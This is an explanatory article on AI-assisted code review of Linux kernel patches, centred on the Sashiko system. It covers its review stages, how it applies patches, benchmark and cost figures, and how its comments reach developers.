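The kernel keeps each network packet in a structure called an skb, short for socket buffer. When packets arrive quickly, the kernel uses a system called NAPI to handle them in batches instead of interrupting its other work for each one. It regularly calls a "poll" function in the network driver and passes it a number called the budget, which limits how many received packets the function should process.

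A driver can call napi_consume_skb() to dispose of an skb it has finished with. During a normal poll, this function tries to put the skb in a cache so that the kernel can quickly reuse it. Caching isn't safe everywhere, so the driver must pass along the budget, which indicates whether the call is inside a normal poll. If the budget is zero, the function skips the cache and uses a slower method that is safe anywhere.

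Suppose a driver always passes 1. This works during a normal poll, but the kernel sometimes calls the poll function with a budget of zero, for instance when netconsole is sending the kernel's log messages over the network. The driver should then pass on the zero. If it passed 1 instead, napi_consume_skb() would use the cache when it shouldn't.

AI reviewers were missing this kind of mistake. The version of Kicinski's patch that went through automated testing shows the old code, in which a one-line comment inside the function indicated that a zero budget meant a call from outside NAPI. The comment didn't specify where a non-zero budget had to come from. A reader could work out the rule from how NAPI operates, but nothing in the comment would make a reviewer suspicious of a fixed budget of 1.

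Kicinski replaced the comment with a full description above the function, in the kernel's reference documentation format. The description states that a non-zero budget must be the one the kernel passed to the poll function, that this budget can sometimes be zero, and that passing zero is always safe. The patch added twelve lines and removed one, without changing how the function works. Jason Xing, in *net* (2026), reviewed it and supported adding more such comments to help AI reviewers.

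In the commit message, Kicinski presented the change as an experiment to see whether the description would help, but he didn't report a result there. A convincing test would require running the same model on the same faulty patches with and without the new text. But the change took little effort, and people writing drivers need the information as much as LLMs do.

### Replacing prompts with kernel documentation

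Four months later, Kicinski wanted to apply the idea much more widely. In *docs: net: updates for old and cobwebbed docs* (26 May 2026), he said he hoped to start giving the kernel's networking documentation to AI reviewers "instead of maintaining a separate repo with review prompts". To prepare for this, he posted ten patches updating that documentation.

One addition concerned checksums, numbers that a receiver uses to detect damaged packets. Kicinski wanted reviewers to know that drivers shouldn't drop packets because of a bad checksum, guidance he didn't think the existing prompts covered. Reading the current documentation had made him slightly doubt that the guidance was worth including in reviews, though he still felt the direction was probably right.

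Other developers had been discussing the same idea for months. In December Ts'o had suggested moving Mason's prompts into the kernel source, so that developers could update them along with the code. Each long-term release would then carry instructions that matched it. Mason agreed. He expected that separate prompts would need many exceptions for different kernel versions.

In April, Christopherson, a KVM developer, called it a "no brainer" to put the detailed facts in the kernel's documentation. The experts who could check them already review changes there, and he didn't want to have to review a separate repository too. He also wanted better KVM documentation for human readers and didn't mind if AI review was what finally got people to write it.

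Stoakes pointed out that the people who know enough to write good documentation are too busy to write it, and that years of encouragement hadn't solved the problem. He thought prompts would be quicker to produce because they would face less scrutiny and need less formatting. The lower scrutiny is also their main weakness, as the errors in Tabba's guides show.

Having an LLM write the documentation could save time but might create a legal problem. Ts'o warned that the copyright status of generated text is unclear and that a model might reproduce part of a published book. He suggested using an LLM to find gaps in the documentation and having a person write the missing text, which he thought should be safe, though he stressed that he wasn't a lawyer. Since most of Mason's subsystem guides are AI-generated, developers may have to rewrite them before adding them to the kernel.

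Gushchin hoped that software could eventually generate prompts from the documentation, leaving out whatever the models already know. For now the separate prompts remain in use, and the August version of the README for the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* still lists them. Tabba writes in his conference abstract that they are kept outside the kernel source and that nobody is formally responsible for them. Developers at a summit earlier in the year had supported moving them into the kernel source, but did not settle what standard they should meet or who would be responsible for mistakes.

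Tabba proposes that each subsystem name someone to look after its review guide, who need not be the code's maintainer. Every claim in the guide would cite the source code or a hardware specification. Every rule would come with a real patch for which developers already know the right verdict, so they could test the rule against it. He offers to go first with KVM on arm64, but he has no automatic way to check that a model with a correct guide will reach the right conclusion.

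## How Sashiko reviews a patch

Review prompts need a program to run them, and on many of the kernel's mailing lists that program is Sashiko. It collects patches from the lists, applies each one to the right version of the kernel's source, sends the model the relevant material, and turns the results into comments.

Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, announced Sashiko on 17 March 2026, after he and his colleagues had worked on it for several months. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch "Sashiko" For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) reports that Google had already used it internally. Sashiko is named after a Japanese style of stitching that reinforces worn cloth and repairs tears with patches.

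In his announcement, Gushchin wrote that the team built Sashiko from scratch, writing it in Rust mostly with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. An LLM therefore probably wrote much of the code. Sashiko is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence and belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux development. Google pays for the computing and the model behind the public service at sashiko.dev. At launch, the service used Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch on the general kernel mailing list and several other lists.

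The case for building Sashiko is that there are too few reviewers. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that code review has always limited how fast large open-source projects can develop.

### Collecting the patches

Sashiko watches lore.kernel.org, the public archive of the kernel's mailing lists, according to its documentation for version 0.2.5. It downloads new messages over NNTP, a protocol for internet newsgroups. The operator chooses which lists to watch in a settings file. Soon after the launch, a developer in a social media thread about Sashiko asked whether the service could cover the list for MPTCP, which lets one connection use several network paths. Another participant told him to email Gushchin.

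Sashiko has to identify which messages contain patches and which patches belong together. A series of five patches usually arrives as six emails, because the author adds a cover letter. Sashiko also has to filter out both replies that quote code and small programs that reproduce bugs, which appear on the same lists. It then records each series in a database and queues it for review.

When sorting messages, Sashiko can mistake a pull request for a patch. In June, derekbarbosa (*fix*) found 40 pull requests among series that had become stuck. A pull request contains no patch to apply, but it often includes a summary of the changed files, which Sashiko mistook for one. Seven had already failed, and 29 were waiting for reviews that could never happen. The proposed fix was to skip messages with "[GIT PULL]" in the subject line.

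### Finding the right version and applying the patch

The unchanged lines in a patch show where its changes go. Sashiko may not be able to apply the patch if those lines differ in its copy of the kernel. The fix for the leaking network driver, for example, might apply to netdev's tree but not to Torvalds's, because netdev had changed the same function a few days earlier.

Authors can avoid the problem by adding a base-commit line with the identifier of the commit they started from. Sashiko tries that commit first. It also looks for other clues, including version numbers in the subject line, and makes a list of versions to try.

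Even with a correct base-commit line, Sashiko sometimes couldn't use the right commit. In nine cases that derekbarbosa found, Sashiko had downloaded the commit, but no branch or tag in its copy of the kernel led to it. Git failed to create a working copy at that commit, so Sashiko couldn't try the patch on its best candidate. The proposed fix creates the working copy at another commit first and then moves it to the right one.

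Version numbers caused a smaller problem. For a series titled "Fixes for 7.1", Sashiko would look for the finished 7.1 release, which might not exist yet. The failed lookups cluttered the logs but did no other harm.

Once it has a candidate, Sashiko tries to apply the patch with `git am`, git's command for emailed patches, and then with the more basic `git apply`. Both require the lines around a change to match exactly, normally three on each side, and derekbarbosa proposed a third attempt that needs only two on each side to match. This would let Sashiko apply patches when the surrounding code had changed slightly. It would also slightly increase the risk of putting a change in the wrong place if similar code appears twice in a file, so Sashiko would label any review that relied on the looser match.

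If every attempt fails, Sashiko marks the series "Failed To Apply" and the model doesn't review it. This may not be the author's fault, since the patch may apply cleanly to the maintainer's tree. It would be worse if the patch applied cleanly to the wrong version, because no failure would be visible and the model could warn about a problem the maintainers had already fixed, or miss one that existed only in their tree.

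The developer credited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with an Assisted-by tag on each of the five proposed commits. The program they repair was built largely with Google's model.

### Reading beyond the patch

Sashiko now has the patch, its message and a copy of the kernel with the change applied. It adds its general prompts and those for the relevant subsystem, which it can identify from the mailing lists the author sent the patch to. Its review protocol also requires the model to read the code around the change, according to a blog post by Brian Exelbierd quoted in LWN's *Exelbierd* (2026).

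A patch for BPF shows why this is necessary. It let BPF programs use the kernel's hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint. Ordinary hashing needs no key, so the author provided no function for setting one, leaving the corresponding pointer NULL. But `bpf_crypto_ctx_create()`, written when every available method had a key, could still call the missing function and crash the kernel.

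*Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show what an AI review can find. The new code looks reasonable on its own, so a model that saw only the changed lines would have had no reason to flag it. The mistake appears only when someone reads the new code alongside the old function.

The model can still fail to open the right file. Reading more of the kernel reduces that risk but costs more, because the operator pays for every token the model reads. Reading more can also lead the model to comment on older bugs that the author didn't cause.

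Because Sashiko reads widely, it may send whole files, related commits and other parts of the kernel's history, along with the patch, to the company that runs the model. According to its documentation, the operator is responsible for having permission to share this material. This hardly matters for patches on a public mailing list, but it matters more to a company checking a driver for an unannounced chip or a developer fixing a security hole that nobody else knows about.

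### From seven sets of concerns to one report

Sashiko 0.2.5 divides a review into eleven stages. In each of the first seven, the model checks the same change for a different kind of problem. The examples below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the model examines | A problem it might find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The aim and design of the change, including its effect on existing programs | A changed setting stops older programs from working |
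| 2. Implementation | Whether the code does what the message claims | The message promises to fix two drivers, but the patch fixes one |
| 3. Execution flow | The possible paths through the code | The code continues after an operation has failed |
| 4. Resources | Memory and other objects, from creation to release | The kernel frees the same memory twice |
| 5. Locking | Code that can run on several processors at once | Two functions each wait for a lock the other holds |
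| 6. Security | Ways to misuse the code | The kernel gives a program memory that still contains old data |
| 7. Hardware | How a driver controls its device | The driver tells the device to read data that isn't ready |

Dividing the work keeps the model from stopping after it finds one obvious problem. It also produces duplicates, because one mistake can belong to several categories. In the earlier RCU example, the code signalled that it had finished reading a route and then used the route to send a packet. The model could report this in stage 4 as a use of memory that the kernel might already have freed, and again in stage 5 as a broken locking rule. It merges such reports in stage 8.

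Stage 9 deals with contradictions. Suppose the model noticed the same line in stage 3 but dismissed the danger because a function in another file takes a reference that keeps the route in memory. Sashiko keeps dismissed concerns as well as active ones, so the model can compare the two and check the code again. If the function does take the reference, the model should drop the warning.

In stage 10, the model rechecks the surviving concerns, removes any it classifies as false and estimates the severity of the rest as critical, high, medium or low. In stage 11, it writes a polite email reply with its comments beneath the relevant lines of the patch, as a human reviewer would.

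These checks can also discard reports of real bugs. The model might merge two separate problems on the same line, or accept a mistaken reason for dismissing one. If the same model both finds and checks the bugs, it can repeat its misunderstanding, especially if the error came from a prompt it used both times. A second model might catch some of these mistakes, which is one reason Kicinski wanted to combine several models on netdev.

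None of the stages runs the kernel to test the suspected bug. To trigger the BPF crash, a developer needs a kernel built with a particular option and a compatible version of one of the build tools. They also need a BPF program that passes the kernel's safety checks and supplies a key for a hash that doesn't use one. The AI review explained the danger but didn't show that a program could reach the faulty call.

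Wu and colleagues built ReproCue to fill this gap. It learns from successful attempts to reproduce old bugs, recording the usual steps in each subsystem and what to do when one fails. One AI agent then writes a test program for the new bug, while another adjusts the kernel and the virtual machine it runs on. ReproCue produced working tests for 49 of 100 recent Sashiko reviews. The other 51 may still be correct, because some kernel bugs need unusual hardware or very precise timing to reproduce. The result suggests that a later version of Sashiko could test many of its findings before sending them.

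Reviewing the same patch twice can also give different results. Sashiko's developers ask contributors who change its AI components to try several reviews before submitting their work, because one good review after a change to a prompt might just be luck.

### Why not use a coding agent?

A developer can give Mason's prompts to a command-line agent such as Claude Code. In the prompts' classic mode, the agent decides what to read, in what order to investigate and when to stop. Sashiko's code fixes the order of the stages, so the model can't skip the locking check to keep investigating a memory leak. The model still decides how to investigate within each stage.

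Sashiko differs less from Mason's newer mode, in which a script prepares the code and the review is split into separate tasks. The main remaining difference is that Sashiko can also run unattended, fetch patches, find the right version and keep the results on a website.

A developer of Lustre, a filesystem for large computing clusters, made a similar point in a comment on LWN. He thought that connecting an LLM to a code review tool was fairly easy, and that the value lay in building a multi-step process and checking that it finds real bugs. He had contributed changes to Sashiko so that his own project, which is separate from the kernel, could use it.

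*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much Sashiko's process adds. The test used 72 memory-management patch series in which human reviewers had raised design questions. One patch, for instance, could clear memory quickly or in a way that let other tasks run more often. Both methods worked, and the better choice depended on how the kernel was configured. The researchers gave Sashiko and several coding agents the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the same instruction to look for such trade-offs.

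| Reviewer | Share of the human reviewers' points found | Share of comments that matched one of those points | Cost per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sashiko | 36.3% | 15.1% | $0.101 |
| Codex | 27.2% | 17.3% | $0.021 |
| OpenCode | 23.6% | 13.6% | $0.033 |

The percentages count a partial match as half. Sashiko found more of the human reviewers' points than Codex did, but a smaller share of its comments matched a point the reviewers had made. On a score that combines the two measures, Sashiko got 0.213 and Codex 0.211, though Sashiko cost nearly five times as much. OpenCode, an open-source agent, scored 0.173.

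The test doesn't quite measure Sashiko's main job, because most of Sashiko's stages look for bugs, and a design can be a poor choice without containing one. A comment could also be right even if no human reviewer had made the same point. Still, the test is one reason to doubt that more stages always mean a better review. Another is that Kicinski's attempts in the spring to use Sashiko with command-line models had worked less well than the prompts alone.

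Developers can now use Sashiko, as they use coding agents, to check their work before emailing it. The command `sashiko review` reviews an author's latest commit on her own computer, and an extra argument makes it review the last three. Sashiko works in a temporary copy of the source, so it doesn't alter her files, and it neither emails the review nor stores it in a database. She still needs access to a model, and the code still goes to the company that runs the model.

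### Models, and what has changed since March

Gushchin tested the launch version mostly with Google's Gemini Pro and Flash models and only a little with Claude. The documentation for Sashiko 0.1.6 listed only Gemini and Claude as supported. Version 0.2.5 adds GitHub's Copilot CLI to that list, and its setup guide also covers Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and the command-line agents Claude Code, Kiro and Devin.

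In March, Gushchin presented Sashiko's independence from command-line tools as a feature. Sashiko still doesn't need one, but with the added agents, an operator can now choose to reach a model through one, perhaps because a company already pays for it.

Version 0.2.5 also works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. This includes much of the software for running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An operator with enough hardware could therefore run Sashiko without sending code to an outside company or paying per token. A developer in the social media thread about Sashiko was trying it with an open-weight model soon after the launch.

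A cheaper model may not give worse reviews. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their design test with other models, Sashiko's combined score was highest, at 0.255, with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, from a Chinese company that usually releases its models' weights. Sashiko scored 0.218 with GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.115 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. With DeepSeek, it found about half of the human reviewers' points. Scores varied much more between models than between Sashiko and Codex on the same model, so an operator's choice of model may matter more than the choice of review program. However, the test didn't include the most capable models from Google or Anthropic.

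It is unclear which model Google's public service runs now. Sashiko's default is still Gemini, and its documentation still gives test results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the launch model, but Google may have since switched models on its own servers. Other operators can choose their own model, and netdev was using Claude in the spring.

Sashiko can now also take changes from GitHub and GitLab, websites where programmers propose changes through a web page instead of a mailing list. The developers call this feature experimental and offer no support for it. Turning it on turns off the mailing-list connection unless the operator changes another setting, which could surprise a kernel maintainer who wanted both.

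At launch, people could read Sashiko's reviews only on the website, but it now emails them to mailing lists that have asked for them. The feature list in version 0.2.5 still describes email support as coming "soon", although the same page gives the address that automated reviews come from.

### What a review costs

Launch coverage reproduced by Conffab shows the summary of a real review, in which Sashiko found one problem in the first patch of a series and graded it high. The review used 1,795,946 input tokens and 2,506 output tokens, or more than 700 input tokens for each output token.

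The patch itself, at perhaps a few thousand tokens, must have been a very small part of that input. The model also reads prompts and kernel code, and the program has to resend much of this material each time the model looks up another file or starts another stage. For instance, 36 requests of 50,000 tokens each would add up to 1.8 million.

Google's list price for Gemini 3.1 Pro that spring was $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, for requests of up to 200,000 tokens. At those rates, the input cost $3.59 and the output 3 cents, for a total of $3.62. If every request had been longer than 200,000 tokens, the higher rates of $4 and $18 would have brought the total to $7.23.

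The real cost could be lower, because Google charges much less for input it has recently processed and stored, and Sashiko repeats a lot of its input. It could also be higher. The count of 2,506 tokens seems very low for a review with several stages, and it may leave out the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which Google bills as output. Sashiko's documentation warns operators not to rely on its usage figures for billing.

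The cost of reviewing patches for the whole kernel also depends on how many arrive. Wu and colleagues put the number at thousands a week. The 18,765 commits in Linux 7.3 give a minimum of about 2,100 a week, or 300 a day, over a nine-week release cycle. Reviewing only those patches, once each, would cost about $1,100 a day at $3.62 per review.

The public service also reviews patches that maintainers later reject, and authors often post several versions of a patch before maintainers accept it. If these bring the total to 1,000 reviews a day, the daily cost rises to about $3,600. The two estimates come to roughly $400,000 and $1.3 million a year. Their weakest assumption is that the pictured review was typical. Google also presumably pays less than its list price to use its own model.

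Reviews could cost much less, since the design test cost 10 cents per series, or $30 a day at 300 reviews. That figure isn't directly comparable with Sashiko's cost, because the researchers used a different model and asked it to look for design questions. But a subsystem with a small budget could probably afford some kind of AI review if it used a cheaper model.

Even the higher estimate is small for Google, though it would be a lot for volunteers. Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, warned soon after the launch that the service depends on a generous company continuing to pay for the model. He recalled that Google once gave kernel developers free Nexus One phones and now expects them to buy their own. He also noted that Sashiko is open source but the Gemini model it uses is proprietary.

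Sashiko now supports more models, which makes part of this problem easier to solve. If Google stopped paying, another company could run the same program with a different model, or the operators could switch to a cheaper one. Changing the model would not address Corbet's other worry, that kernel developers might lose the ability to do their own reviews while the free service lasts.

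## How the comments reach developers

When Google opened Sashiko to the public in March 2026, patch authors had to visit a website to read its reviews and received no notice that a review existed. Gushchin has since added email, and some subsystems have found other ways to deliver the comments. Depending on the delivery method, a maintainer may check the comments first, or the author may get them as the model wrote them.

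### Public websites

In May, Sashiko still posted its reviews only to sashiko.dev unless a subsystem had asked for email, as Christopherson explained in *Sashiko review email for kvm* (2026). Anyone can read the reviews there, and no person checks them before they appear.

Maintainers can forget to check the site. In *Sashiko reviews for the LSM mailing list* (2026), Mickaël Salaün wrote that most of the reviews of patches for Landlock, a kernel security feature, were valuable, but that he had forgotten to look several times. Using the site also adds work, because kernel developers discuss patches by email. Christopherson complained of having to click through to the site and copy a comment into the original thread. According to Gushchin in *Stop false review statements* (2026), some maintainers replied to patches with links to the reviews before Sashiko could send email.

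Some of this work may have become easier. Gushchin said in his launch announcement that developers were already adding support for the site to b4 and hkml, two tools for handling patches from mailing lists.

A developer in the graphics subsystem, drm, wanted AI reviews but didn't want to "pollute the mailing list with them", at least at first. His solution, described in *drm subsystem AI patch review* (2026), was to publish them in a separate archive that works like the kernel's own list archives, so developers could read them with their usual tools and people who didn't want them wouldn't receive them.

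### Email, one mailing list at a time

BPF was emailing automated reviews before Sashiko's launch, and Gushchin cited it as the model for Sashiko's email. He planned to let each subsystem choose whether to send Sashiko's reviews to the patch's author, the maintainers, volunteers or everyone on the thread. The settings are in a public file in Sashiko's source code. By mid-June the file listed 41 kernel mailing lists, according to Salaün.

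The developers of MTD, the subsystem for flash memory chips, considered the choices that summer. In *Sashiko to track linux-mtd* (2026), Miquel Raynal linked to Sashiko's guide for maintainers and asked who should get the email, whether there should be an embargo (presumably a delay before the review becomes public), and whether Sashiko should also send an email when it has found nothing.

Raynal favoured replying to everyone, without an embargo. Michael Walle preferred that reviews go only to the maintainers, who would check the comments and forward them, because he feared that patch authors would respond to useless or wrong suggestions. Takahiro Kuwano leaned towards the same approach. It protects authors from false alarms but gives maintainers more messages to read.

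Both Raynal and Walle leaned towards wanting a message when Sashiko found nothing. Krzysztof Kozlowski had objected to such messages in May, in the thread about false review statements. Several other bots test kernel patches, and he asked Gushchin to imagine maintainers' mailboxes if they all reported every success. He wanted the messages to go only to people who had asked for them. Gushchin replied that all the email settings had come from maintainers, some of whom wanted reviews on their public lists. Gushchin had already agreed to pause the Reviewed-by tags in these messages. The tags had started a separate dispute about recording AI reviews in commits.

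Danilo Krummrich, who had asked for email reviews on the list for the kernel's core driver code, worried that an author who received a review privately might change a patch on Sashiko's advice before the human reviewers had discussed it. He wanted the private emails to tell authors to raise the comments on the list first. Gushchin thought it simpler to copy the list, so that there would be "a second pair of eyes".

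The settings also apply to whole mailing lists, but many patches go to several lists. On 18 May Christopherson noticed that Sashiko had sent its reply to one of his patches only to him and to linux-hyperv, the list for Microsoft's virtualisation system, although he had addressed the patch to many more people. He had been answering Sashiko's comments, most of which he thought very good, without realising that most of the patch's recipients couldn't see them.

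Gushchin explained in *sashiko-bot's Cc list on reviews* (2026) that Sashiko was following its settings for linux-hyperv. It could reply to everyone instead, but he expected this to cause friction with developers who strongly oppose AI.

When a patch goes to several lists, Sashiko combines their settings. Krummrich pointed out that the Rust list receives patches containing Rust code for any part of the kernel, including subsystems that haven't asked for email reviews. Gushchin hoped to have Sashiko identify a patch's main list and follow that list's settings, but said this wouldn't always be possible.

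Christopherson wanted Sashiko to email its reviews for KVM on x86, the processor family used in most PCs and servers. But x86 shares its mailing list with KVM's other architectures, and Sashiko couldn't tell which architecture a patch was for. He half-seriously suggested that Sashiko could send reviews to the general kernel list whenever a subsystem hadn't opted in, since he found email easy to filter. He then asked the other KVM maintainers, and one of them, Janosch Frank, wanted no more than one message per thread, with a link to the findings. Christopherson argued for a separate email about each patch, because with only a link, people would still have to copy comments from the website.

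He announced on 22 May, in *[ANNOUNCE] Email reviews from Sashiko enabled for kvm@* (2026), that Sashiko would email the author and copy the KVM list, but not the patch's other recipients. Authors don't have to answer Sashiko unless the maintainers of their part of KVM require it, but if Sashiko finds a real flaw, a person will probably ask the author to fix it.

Paul Moore was more cautious about the security list. He had just started a trial of Sashiko on the list for SELinux, a system of access controls. He had no objection to email in principle, but he wanted developers on the wider security list to see the reviews on the website first. Salaün replied that without email almost nobody would look at them, so there would be no real experiment.

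### Patchwork and forwarded comments

Netdev runs its own AI reviews as one of the checks in patchwork. A log from these checks shows that a script started one review by sending the patch series' number to netdev's review server, naming the tree for fixes and requesting Mason's newer mode. The server returned a link to the review, but the link included an access token, which works like a password.

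Netdev seems to limit who can read a new review. Kicinski posted one to the mailing list in March, and a link to it that Fernando Fernandez Mancera later shared has no token. Maintainers can probably make a review public once they have decided to use it.

In May, netdev was not yet emailing its reviews automatically, so comments reached the list when someone forwarded them, as Horman had done with the virtio_net finding in 2025. A forwarded comment becomes part of the ordinary review, and the patch's author can change the patch or explain why the comment is wrong, as Gorski did with the mistaken NULL pointer warning.

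Netdev's maintainers don't have time for checking. The steering committee had made automatic email conditional on adding a second model. By August Kicinski had the budget for several models, so netdev may have started sending email automatically since then, but the passage about the models doesn't cover how authors get the results.

Google's copy of Sashiko was also reviewing netdev's patches, and its comments were public from the start. On 6 April Nicolai Buchwitz, in *[PATCH net-next] docs* (2026), proposed adding a short section on AI review to netdev's documentation. The section would tell patch authors to check sashiko.dev for findings and "address valid ones before a maintainer has to relay the same questions". Authors, rather than maintainers, would then have to separate real bugs from false alarms.

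Buchwitz's example of a Sashiko review on the list was a review that Kicinski had posted in March, but Fernandez Mancera pointed out that it came from netdev's own system. Buchwitz admitted confusing the two systems, which used the same prompts with different models, and agreed to rewrite the section to distinguish them. The new section had probably not been added by 28 April, when Kicinski told Kharat that he had no authoritative page to cite.

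An author who finds a real bug this way can stop maintainers from applying the patch while she fixes it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, she can put the line `pw-bot: changes-requested` in any email in the thread, and a bot will change the state of the whole series in patchwork. Netdev's maintainers can do the same when they forward a comment they think is right.

The table compares the main arrangements. They have changed quickly, and several had been in place for only a few weeks or months.

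| Subsystem | How the reviews reached authors | Did a person check them first? |
|---|---|---|
| Networking, spring 2026 | People forwarded comments from netdev's own reviews; Google's reviews were on sashiko.dev | Yes for netdev's own, no for Google's |
| BPF, by March 2026 | Automated email | No |
| Memory management, at Sashiko's launch | On sashiko.dev | No |
| KVM, from 22 May 2026 | Email to the author, copied to the KVM list | No |
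| MTD, July 2026 | Still under discussion; two developers wanted email to go only to maintainers | Yes, under their proposal |

### An author's side answers first

Developers can take over the checking, as happened with a patch to a driver for Nvidia's network cards. The patch, the fourth of five in a series, changed how the driver sets aside memory for XDP, which runs BPF programs on packets as soon as they arrive. On 5 April Dragos Tatulea replied to the second version of the patch with "sashiko says:", followed by the comments and his assessment of them.

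In *net/mlx5e* (2026), Kicinski thanked Tatulea for "reviewing the review", a task that Kicinski said takes up a lot of maintainers' time. Tatulea had fetched the comments himself, so no maintainer had to send them to him. He also explained his reasoning in his reply to the list, so the maintainers could check it without starting from scratch.

Mark Bloch, also writing for Nvidia, said the company had begun running Sashiko internally. It now had three AI tools reviewing each commit, and he thought developers should read the comments from all of them. A series of five patches therefore produces 15 reviews, and a second version produces another 15. Bloch called the load manageable "at the moment". He also wanted official guidance on which tools authors should run before posting, so that obvious mistakes would never reach the list.

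Kicinski invited him to write it, but also wanted Nvidia's developers to review more in public, so that their recommendation would reflect what happens on the list and not just inside the company. Catching a bug privately saves the maintainers some work, but an experienced developer who reviews other people's patches saves them much more.

### Reviews before posting

When a developer runs a review on her own computer, only she sees the comments, and she decides what to do about each one. Like Nvidia's internal reviews, a review run this way can catch a bug before the patch is public.

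In April, in the thread about local reviews, Kicinski recommended to Kharat that individual contributors give the review prompts directly to an LLM. He said developers who can pay for API access to a model could use Sashiko, which seemed to give better results, though not always.

The public reviews may still find problems after a clean result. A few days earlier, Kicinski had noticed that different models catch different kinds of bugs. Gemini easily found mistakes in code that lets devices read and write memory directly, while Claude, Codex and "whatever the Meta one is called externally" missed them. An author who had checked such a driver with Claude could still get a valid comment from Google's Sashiko. Kicinski had apparently tried a Meta model by April, but his remark doesn't show whether netdev was using one for its reviews.

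Andrew Lunn, another netdev developer, reminded Kharat about the ordinary tests, which authors can also run themselves. Netdev's rules already forbid posting patches just to put them through its automated checks. An author who waits for the public AI review to find her bugs uses the list in much the same way, and she must then post the whole series again.

### Bugs that were already there

Suppose the patch for the leaking network driver changes a function that has been missing a lock for years. Sashiko reads the whole function and may report the missing lock, even though the patch author didn't write that code. The author may not know how to fix it, and the fix would belong in a separate patch anyway.

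Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, measured how often this happens in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026). He downloaded Sashiko's reviews of 406 patch series from the memory-management list as of 1 April. Of these, 252 had at least one finding, and the full text was available for 204. He sorted the 466 findings with an LLM-written program that looked for phrases such as "this patch adds" or "not introduced by this patch".

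| What the finding was about | Share of findings | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The patch itself | 72% | 74 words |
| How the patch works with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| An older bug | 9% | 62 words |
| Unclear | 8% | 47 words |

Comments on older bugs were concentrated in 19 per cent of the reviews. In those reviews, they added about 19 lines and took up 28 per cent of the text on average, though in a few they took up more than three quarters. Exelbierd put an author's chance of getting a review that raised older bugs at about one in five, but that figure covers only reviews with findings. Across all 406 series, the chance is closer to one in eight.

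The true figure is probably higher, because the program recognises an older bug only if Sashiko labels it as one. The LWN comment *does this undercount "complains about existing problem" ?* (pm215, 2026) links to a review that described an existing problem without labelling it as old. Unlabelled cases are worse for patch authors, who first have to work out that they didn't cause the bug.

Exelbierd also wondered whether Sashiko kept reporting the same old bugs. He compared reviews from 16 subsystems and found only one pair of very similar findings, which came from two similar patches by the same author. But Sashiko had been public for only two weeks, and repeats could become more common as more patches touch the same files.

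On 24 April, in *[GIT PULL] Networking deletions for 7.1* (2026), Gushchin described a plan to stop Sashiko from reporting the older bugs in reviews of new patches. Sashiko would instead put them in a database, remove duplicates, and sort them by source file and subsystem. Maintainers could then look up the bugs in their own code.

Gushchin worried that many of the bugs would stay in the database forever. An author already working on a file has a reason to fix what Sashiko finds there, while someone opening a long list of bugs has to choose one and learn the code first. He suggested letting each subsystem decide.

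Pratyush Yadav shared the worry. He said he could quickly write a small fix for an older bug nearby while a patch was fresh in his mind, but would be less likely to search a database for such bugs. He suggested keeping the older bugs in the review but showing them separately, so that authors could skip them. He added that the extra comments bother him less because his subsystems get far fewer patches than networking.

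Jason Xing was more concerned about people who contribute only once. He thought reports of older bugs were very useful to maintainers and regular developers but a burden on someone who came to fix one thing. He suggested a public list, like the one syzbot keeps for its crash reports, where anyone could pick a bug to fix.

The database would also need a careful filter, because if Sashiko moved every comment about old code there, an author could miss a bug that her own patch had exposed. The 12 per cent of findings about how a patch works with existing code include some of the most valuable, such as the BPF crash, where a new hash feature triggered a fault in an older function.

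Kicinski asked whether an LLM could write the fixes too, since it would already have all the information from the review. Gushchin guessed that fewer than half of the bugs were simple enough, though he admitted he might be "wildly off". Even experienced developers often need long discussions and several versions of a patch to fix a bug.

The Linux Foundation's feature list for Sashiko 0.2.5 includes neither Gushchin's database nor a separate display for older bugs. BPF dealt with part of the problem in its summer announcement, *[ANN] Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs*, which told developers to expect more reports to be marked "Won't Fix" and warned that fixing 100 bugs that never occur in real life "is not a success story". It also warned that maintainers would ignore patches from people who only forward AI output to the list and don't review anyone else's patches.

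## How many bugs the reviews find and how often they are wrong

Sashiko's developers have published one large test of how many bugs it finds. When Gushchin announced the program in March, he reported that, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it had found 53 per cent of 1,000 recent bugs. Sashiko's README gives 53.6 per cent. The developers have only roughly estimated how often its comments are wrong, based on a limited number of manual checks.

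### A test made from Fixes tags

A Fixes tag names the commit that introduced a bug, so the kernel's history can be used to test Sashiko on known bugs. The tester takes a recent fix, follows its tag back to the faulty commit, has Sashiko review that commit as if someone had just posted it, and compares the review with the fix.

Suppose a commit from 2024 added the code that handles an unplugged network cable but did not release a block of memory, and someone fixed the leak in January 2026. Sashiko's review of the 2024 commit counts as a hit if it warns about the leak, and as a miss if it only mentions a confusing variable name.

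Many cases are harder to score. A review might identify the right function but the wrong line, or warn vaguely that memory "may leak" on some path. Neither the announcement nor the README explains how the developers decided whether such a comment counted. The README mentions a benchmark tool for comparing reviews with known bugs. An LLM probably did the scoring, because scoring 1,000 reviews by hand after every change to the prompts would take far too long. Lenient scoring could have raised the result considerably.

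Chance in the choice of bugs matters less. With 1,000 bugs and a result of 53.6 per cent, the standard error is √(0.536 × 0.464 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so another random sample of 1,000 bugs would usually give a result within about three points of this one. Sashiko can also find different bugs when it reviews the same patch twice, which adds a little more variation.

The developers didn't filter the sample, so it included build failures and performance problems that Gushchin considered very hard or impossible to spot by reading code. He didn't say what share of the sample these made up. If they were a fifth of it and Sashiko missed them all, Sashiko would have found 67 per cent of the rest.

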